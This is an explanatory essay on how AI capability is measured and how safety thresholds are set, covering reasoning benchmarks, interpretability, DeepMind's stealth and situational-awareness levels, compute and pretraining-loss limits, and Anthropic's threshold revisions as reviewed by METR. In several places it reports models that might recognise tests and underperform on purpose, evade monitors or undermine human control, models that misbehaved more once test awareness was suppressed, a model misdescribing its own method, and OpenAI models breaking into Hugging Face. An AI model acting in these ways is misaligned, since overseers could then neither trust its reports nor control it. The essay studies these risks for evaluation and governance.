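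The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, but it does not explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. The output limit explains less than Lawsen thought. He calculated that it would be a problem from about eight discs, but he assumed that the text grows with the square of the number of moves, while a plain list grows in proportion to it. At 10 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per move, the 1,023 moves for ten discs take about 10,000 tokens. Claude had a limit of 64,000 tokens and was already failing at ten discs.

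A model could also fail because of occasional slips. If it gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, it should solve the eight-disc puzzle in 77 per cent of attempts and the ten-disc puzzle in 36 per cent. At 99 per cent per move, those figures fall to 8 per cent and almost zero. A small, steady error rate can therefore make the score collapse suddenly, even if the model's ability does not.

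Either side could have made its explanation testable by committing to a prediction before the experiment:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model can't carry out long procedures | It fails at about the same number of discs even if it gives a few moves at a time |
| The answer doesn't fit | Failures start where the list reaches the limit, and doubling the limit adds about one disc |
| The model makes occasional slips | The error rate per move on five discs predicts the success rate on ten |

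Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, ran something close to the first of these tests. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, and the models still struggled at around eight discs. This is evidence that the output limit isn't the whole explanation. But when the researchers used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty. A puzzle with more pairs can be easier if the boat is bigger, since the same pattern of crossings repeats.

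Part of the disagreement was about the word "reasoning". Lawsen's test measured whether a model knew a method well enough to write a program for it, although the model may have memorised such a famous method. Apple's test measured whether a model could carry the method out by writing 1,023 correct moves, so the two results could both be right. Apple's test also included no comparison with people, many of whom would make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves. The experiments support the claim that these models could not reliably carry out long procedures in text. They do not show that the models' thinking was an illusion, and nobody had said in advance what would show that it was real.

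### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies the calculations inside a model and can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from written lists of moves, without ever showing it a board. The model might have memorised which moves tend to follow which, or it might have learned to keep track of the board.

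The researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and it usually succeeded. But a model may contain information that it doesn't use, so they also changed the activity to represent a different board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which is strong evidence that it was using an internal picture of the game.

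Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a similar method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, they found signs of the word "rabbit" in its internal activity before it began the line that would end with that word. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This is evidence of planning that an evaluator could not have got from the poem alone.

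The same paper shows why human categories can mislead. To add 36 and 59, the model used one route to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit, then combined the results. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Either method would earn full marks on an arithmetic test, and the model's own account describes the wrong one. The difference could matter because the two methods might fail in different ways on unfamiliar sums.

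These methods cannot yet certify that a competence is absent. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If researchers find no sign of planning in a model, it may still plan in a form their tools miss. A positive control would help here too. Researchers could train a model to plan in a known way and report how often their tools detect it.

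### Instrumental reasoning as a safety threshold

Google DeepMind's safety framework includes competences of this kind. In February 2025, the company added two levels for instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. The worry is that a model might use this ability to escape supervision. Both levels depend on situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances, and stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches Level 1 if it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". It reaches Level 2 if this remains true even when an automated monitor reads its written reasoning.

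The names of the levels refer to something inside the model, but the definitions also depend on the people and software monitoring it. A company could therefore move a model from above Level 2 to below it by improving the monitoring, without changing the model.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) describes 16 tests of the two competences, five for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. Phuong and colleagues found no worrying level of either in the models of the time. They argue that a model that can't pass these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. This argument assumes that severe harm of this kind requires the tested abilities, and that a model that has them will show them in the tests. If both assumptions are true, evaluators can warn of harm before it occurs, which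 they can't do by measuring effects.

The second assumption is weaker, because a model with excellent situational awareness might recognise the test and fail on purpose. A low score could therefore mean that the model has very little ability or that it has enough to hide what it can do. To tell these apart, evaluators can train the model directly on similar tasks and see whether its score rises much faster than practice would explain. They can also use interpretability methods to suppress internal activity linked to recognising a test. Anthropic (2025) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model misbehaved more often in some cases. A company could commit in advance to treating a large rise in the stealth score after such a change as proof that the first result was unreliable.

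### Competence and consciousness

Some people would say that none of this evidence shows real understanding. The philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. On this view, a machine could pass every test and still only simulate intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, set aside the version of this view that requires subjective experience because it offers "no falsifiable test for engineering progress". If two systems behave identically and respond the same way to every internal change, no experiment of this kind can show that only one of them feels anything.

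That objection is sound for experience, but it doesn't apply to functional competences, which are defined by what they enable a system to do. For example, researchers predicted that changing the Othello model's internal board would change its moves. That prediction could have been wrong, and testing it didn't require deciding whether the model was conscious. DeepMind's levels don't require this either, since a model that can deceive its monitors is equally hard to control whether or not it has experiences.

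Goldfeder and colleagues themselves accept some claims about competence. They prefer definitions based on learning to those based on doing, because the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks is an obvious measure of learning. A list of tasks that a system can already do has no natural end.

Defenders of competence measures can also argue that they help predict performance. Evaluators can't use a model's score of 90 per cent on legal questions to predict its score on medical ones unless they assume that both depend on a shared ability. That assumption is useful only if it improves the prediction. To test this, evaluators could estimate the abilities of 40 models from 15 benchmarks and use the estimates to predict the models' scores on five others. They would then compare the errors with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that each model will match its past average. If the ability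 estimates predicted no better than the rule, evaluators would have no reason to prefer them.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with 15 language models and 63 tasks. They rated each question on 18 scales, including how much reasoning and knowledge it required, and estimated each model's ability on the same scales from its results. They then predicted which new questions each model would answer correctly. Their predictions were better than those of programs trained directly on the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

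This is good evidence that competence measures can carry information that individual task scores lack. It does not support any particular list of human abilities, and it comes from questions whose answers evaluators could check. Forecasting whether a model will undermine its overseers during months of unsupervised work is harder, because there are few past results to learn from and no safe way to collect many more.

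## Are training compute and pretraining loss better limits?

Evaluators have to infer a model's competence from its behaviour, and the model can mislead them if it recognises the test. Training compute and pretraining loss avoid this problem because a developer can get both from its own records. Laws in Europe and California already use training compute, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on pretraining loss.

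### Counting operations

Engineers usually estimate the number of operations used in pretraining with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, or about six in total. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

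*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why a training compute threshold appealed to regulators. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which governments can track. Past runs also show roughly how capable a model of a given size will be. A developer can therefore know before training starts that it will exceed the threshold, whereas a capability test requires a trained model.

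The example above would exceed the training compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act but fall below the one in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Main duties for developers over the line | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a report with each new model and report the gravest incidents; those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
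| Can the developer rebut it? | Yes, with evidence that its model does not pose systemic risk | No |
| Can the law reach a model under the line? | Yes, if the Commission designates it | No |

California's law defines a "frontier model" as any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer can't avoid the label by showing that its model lacks particular capabilities. Crossing the EU's threshold creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the developer can try to disprove.

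Neither law requires developers to stop at its compute threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policies, so its threshold mainly determines who must disclose information. Disclosure also depends on other definitions in the law. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The gap seems to have been in the incident-reporting rules, so a different compute threshold might not have closed it.

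### How a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues, whose paper describes the method behind Epoch AI's index, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take:

- after one year, 10^26 / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25
- after two years, 10^26 / 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

A developer could build an equally capable model below California's compute threshold almost immediately, and below the EU's after about 15 months. The sixfold figure is an average, and differences between developers can be larger. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that the company's training method needs 15 to 127 times less compute than those of four leading open models to predict one set of unseen text equally well.

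Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the count includes the training that followed pretraining. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could still be above 10^26, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

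If even one Claude model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 and has to publish a safety framework. But it wouldn't have to publish the report the law requires with each new frontier model for any Claude model below that threshold, however capable. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would still cover a model trained with, say, 5 × 10^25.

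backslashN draws a more worrying conclusion about international agreements that rely on inspectors to monitor large computing centres. If a frontier model takes less compute than outsiders assumed, a secret project could train a dangerous one in a centre too small for inspectors to watch.

Regulators can change a compute threshold, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on its purpose. To keep covering models with a particular dangerous capability, they would have to lower it every year, and it would soon apply to universities and small firms. If they wanted to cover only the few most advanced models, they would have to raise it as companies buy more chips, and it would no longer cover models that were alarming two years earlier.

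### What pretraining loss measures

Loss depends on what a model has learned, so developers can't use better training methods to get around a loss limit as they can with a compute limit. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text. Its loss on one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if *p* is 1 and about 0.69 if *p* is one half. The pretraining loss is the average over many tokens, normally from text that developers kept out of training, and a lower loss means better predictions.

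Perplexity is the same information on another scale:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures loss on a set of its own computer code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 per cent for the first model to 47 per cent for the last. These gains multiply across tokens, so over a file of 1,000 tokens, a loss 0.23 lower per token makes the correct text e^230, or about 10^100, times more probable.

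### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

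The figures may explain why he wanted a limit soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. A developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months at the new pace, or almost three years at the old one. But the acceleration may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility and that OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small.

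Loss has advantages as a limit. Developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which is why Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that loss has continued to track progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. A benchmark stops being useful once models reach a perfect score. Loss can't run out in quite the same way, but it can't fall to zero either, because some of any text is unpredictable. Nobody knows how low it can go, and Pachocki himself listed this among the proposal's difficulties.

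### What the measure leaves out

In reply, Kaplan accepted that companies need shared measures, included Anthropic's own loss curve, and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 50 after pretraining, and reinforcement learning raises that to 25 out of 50. The model is now far more useful to a mathematician, or to an attacker if the task is breaking into a network. But its pretraining loss is the same, because developers measured it before reinforcement learning began. Measuring the loss again afterwards wouldn't help much, because reinforcement learning rewards success at tasks rather than accurate prediction of existing text. Letting the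 model reason at length before it answers doesn't lower its perplexity either, according to Pachocki.

Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which resembles Epoch AI's. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
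| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable by 12 points. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages. A loss limit set just past GPT-4 would have allowed most of that progress.

The second drawback is that a developer can change the number by choosing different training methods or a different test format. The third is that if companies aren't allowed to improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Kaplan as saying this "may be a more dangerous path". One reason to think so is that reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score,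 including tricks its designers didn't intend.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think reinforcement learning may already be enough to turn an existing raw model into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then help build still smarter ones without breaking the limit. They still support Pachocki's proposal because even an incomplete limit would slow companies down, and other limits could be added later.

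Larsen and colleagues worry more about unused progress. Companies under a limit would keep discovering better training methods and could apply them all at once when the limit ended. A rival could also steal these methods. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too, but no single number measures the progress of that research.

### How a developer could game a loss limit

A loss limit gives a company a reason to make its model look less capable than it is, the opposite of its incentive on an ordinary benchmark. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model never produces the letter Z but could still be extremely capable. The model gives every Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test makes its average loss infinite.

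An auditor would notice that, but smaller distortions could be enough. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a new model's true loss is 0.66. If the company trains it to give one token in every hundred 1/150 of the probability it should, the average loss rises by about 0.01 × ln 150 ≈ 0.05, to 0.71. If the affected tokens all belong to one style of code formatting, the model can still program well in another. To catch this, auditors would have to inspect the training data and methods, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out what it had learned. The limit would then depend on elicitation, as capability tests do.

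Honest developers can also report different losses for equally good predictions if their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each predict a 1,000-character passage with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives 0.2 for both. Magic makes a similar correction by reporting loss per byte, a standard unit of stored text.

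That doesn't solve the problem of different test data. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and Kaplan says that only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared dataset. The third party would have to keep the dataset secret, or the text could end up in the next model's training data. Larsen and colleagues' support for the proposal also depends on a reasonable third party judging compliance, and Pachocki doesn't name one.

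### Kaplan's alternative

According to oaoage, Kaplan wants companies to track a combination of overall capability, AI's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The companies would share their data, and outside evaluators would audit them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

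These measures would distinguish GPT-4o from o3. They would also bring back problems that training measures seemed to avoid, since a model might hide its ability to evade monitoring, and companies could disagree about how to combine the results. Kaplan's plan is so far a list of things to track. To work as a limit, it would need a cutoff for each measure and a rule for when a model passes one cutoff but not the others.

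### From crossing the line to danger

An auditor with access to a developer's records could check fairly quickly whether a model had crossed a compute limit and, given an agreed test, whether it had crossed a loss limit. Whether models that cross either limit are more dangerous than those that don't is a separate empirical question. The comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 is evidence against the simplest version of the claim for loss, that models with lower loss are more dangerous. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as observing that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

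Pachocki's forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 could begin to fill that gap if he made it more specific, since "transformative capabilities" could describe almost any impressive result. He could predict that a model at 0.70, after a stated amount of reinforcement learning, would take over a particular mock network in at least half of its attempts, and that models at 0.76 with the same later training would not. If the weaker models also succeeded, the limit would come too late to prevent that danger.

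Larsen and colleagues already think, for several reasons, that companies should slow down, so they don't need the forecast to be right. For their purposes, a limit only has to slow progress, just as a speed limit can reduce accidents without marking the exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous. But staying within such a limit isn't evidence that a company's model is safe, so the company would still have to test what the finished model can do.

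## What happened when safety policies used the pace of AI progress as a threshold?

Training compute and loss describe how a developer made a model. A developer can also track how quickly its models are improving. If AI does more of the research, each new model could help build the next one sooner, and a company might reach other dangerous capabilities before it had prepared for them. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore written the pace of AI progress into their safety frameworks. Anthropic's threshold has been tested more thoroughly. The company rewrote it three times in 2026, and METR then spent eleven weeks investigating how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

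### From a junior researcher to a doubled pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with better training methods. If a company doubles its computing power and learns to get twice as much from each operation, its effective compute rises fourfold.

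Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold is defined by the tasks a model can do, compared with a junior employee who works remotely. The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, is defined by a model's effect on the pace of AI progress. A model at AI R&D-4 would need strong protection against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, and Anthropic would have to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model pursued the wrong goals. At AI R&D-5, the protection would also have to work against states.

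Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. As a shortcut, Anthropic could show that the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. This shortcut stopped being much use as models improved. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could already do many tasks of that length, so Anthropic had to judge more directly whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

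On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it admitted that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, much like the written case it would have had to make if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible way to handle the doubt, since an unnecessary report does little harm and nobody had to settle whether the threshold had been crossed.

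Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both thresholds with a new one, the point at which a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the growth of AI's overall abilities. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the growth of overall abilities.

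Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple, so effective compute rises 9-fold. At twice the normal pace, effective compute would rise 81-fold in one year, as much as in two normal years. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not achieve that, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

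| Version | Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Replacing an entry-level researcher (AI R&D-4); dramatically faster effective scaling (AI R&D-5) |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of past progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Replacing all research scientists and engineers, or doubling the pace expected without much help from AI |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Replacing all research scientists and engineers, or doubling both that expected pace and the fastest earlier pace |

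The July change dealt with a case that the April wording had handled badly. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale, and would now gain only 5 without AI's help because new ideas are harder to find. With AI's help, they still gain 10. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), this would count as a doubling, since 10 is twice 5, but under the July version it does not, because models are improving no faster than before.

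Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't indicate. That is a good reason, but the AI in this example contributes as much to research as one that raises the gain from 5 to 10 in a field that isn't slowing. The threshold therefore depends on the state of the field as well as on what the model can do. The change also made the threshold harder to reach, about five weeks before Anthropic said publicly that its speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2.

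### The current wording

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says it will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also treat it as met if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has these parts:

| Part | Anthropic's words |
|---|---|
| Speed | "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" |
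| Comparison | "both the rate we'd expect and the fastest rate of extended progress" without significant help from AI |
| Cause | "it is plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research" or engineering |
| Direction | The trend, if it continues, "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling, but only has to find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause. The fastest earlier pace must cover at least three generations of models, so a single release can't set the baseline. The threshold has no minimum period for the new pace, no named test of "aggregate capabilities" and no rule for an estimate whose margin of error includes a factor of 2. Anthropic acknowledges in the list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

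### What crossing the threshold requires

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that unconditional promise in Version 3.0, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. A model over the current threshold counts as "highly capable", and what Anthropic must then do depends largely on its competitors.

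| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| The public version of its report on the model's risks leaves out important information | A full review by at least one outside organisation |
| There is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
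| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| There is neither kind of evidence | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row probably comes closest to the situation in late 2026. OpenAI and Google have models that compete with Anthropic's, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence of a long lead. It would also struggle to show that all its rivals had strong safety measures. Crossing the threshold would therefore probably lead to an outside review and more work on security and monitoring, but would not automatically trigger a pause.

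Even the review depends on Anthropic's own judgement. The company has to arrange one only if it decides that a model is over the threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. METR's reviews in 2026 happened without such a decision.

### Just below two

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research and concluded in May that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. METR (2026) thought a survey of employees' use of the models showed little about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated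 R&D" section*, the report also relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

In the August report, Anthropic said that growth in its models' abilities was faster than linear but short of the doubling specified in its policy, according to *AI hallucinating misleading information*. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). "Model 2" was an internal system that appeared more powerful than anything Anthropic had released.

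*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Publicly, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

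METR's suggestion is fair. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 per cent, and nobody can measure a year of AI progress that precisely. Anthropic's public wording accurately described its central estimate, but readers could easily have concluded that the company was confident of being below the threshold. A rule for handling uncertainty would have prevented the problem. For example, if Anthropic had promised to act once the chance of a doubling reached 25 per cent, it would have had to publish that chance instead of saying whether its best guess was above or below 2.

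In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its own measurements on the same day. It kept the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time investigators at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The investigators interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the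 investigators did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of the exact multiple and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale.

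| Estimate | New pace divided by old pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

If Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year, a pace of 1.9 means they now gain 19. The confidence interval is good evidence that progress has sped up, because even its lower end is well above 1. But it includes 1.6 and 2.4, so it doesn't show whether the pace has doubled. The choice of analysis matters about as much as the random error, since some reasonable methods found almost no acceleration.

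METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The result also depends on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the release of Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change in pace. The internal models' scores make that explanation much harder to defend. Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 with the release of Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier to about 1.7 in a later report on its Haiku model.

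Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. This makes it less likely that the investigators found an acceleration because they expected one. But the finding covers only tasks with clear instructions and answers, whereas the policy refers to aggregate capabilities. Models could improve twice as fast at such tasks without doing so at choosing research questions.

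METR guessed that AI's help accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though other factors had probably contributed to the rise in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help others do the same.

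METR kept the right to tell readers what kind of evidence was hidden and whether its findings depended on it. Readers can therefore judge roughly how much they are taking on trust, but not whether they would have drawn the same conclusion. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In early November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra thought Anthropic had probably met it already, based on METR's public findings that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report.

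### What employees report and what trials measure

According to Cotra, Anthropic employees say informally that internal models multiply what they can do by about 12. This is much higher than METR's 1.9, but the figures don't contradict each other, because the employees are describing their own work while METR measured how fast the models improve. Cotra explains how one could lead to the other.

AI progress comes from more computing power and better training methods. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, each triples effective compute. If computing power still triples, effective compute can grow 81-fold in a year only if training methods improve 27-fold, which is equal to three years of ordinary improvements (3 × 3 × 3).

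They also need computing power for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, labour and experimental computing are equally important, so the pace of improvement grows with the square root of labour. Tripling that pace takes 3², or 9, times as much labour. The same model gives these results:

| Research labour multiplied by | Pace of improvement in training methods | Overall pace of AI progress |
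|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The table shows why Anthropic's April clarification mattered. If the threshold had meant a doubling of researchers' productivity, the company would have crossed it once overall progress sped up by a factor of about 1.2. Under the meaning Anthropic chose, researchers have to become about nine times as productive to cross it.

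Cotra thinks the necessary figure is now about 10, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. She notes that this fits well with the employees' figure of 12, but the agreement only weakly supports that figure. In the simple model, any increase in labour from 4-fold to 12-fold gives an overall pace between 1.5 and 2.2, all within METR's confidence interval.

People's estimates of their own speed may also be unreliable. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. *wunan's shortform* quotes a post about an Anthropic report in which heavy users of a new model estimated how much it had increased their productivity. The median estimate was that it had doubled, and the mean was that it had more than tripled. A commenter there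 did not believe the estimates and cited METR's trial.

By 2026, such a trial had become harder to run. METR (2026) found that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, a trial will underestimate its benefits. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. It also couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR believed AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

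Suppose ten developers would take part in an ideal trial. AI makes five of them 3 times as fast and the other five 1.2 times as fast, for an average of 2.1. If four of the first group refuse to work without AI, the average for the remaining six is 1.5. A trial may lose more of these developers as the tools improve.

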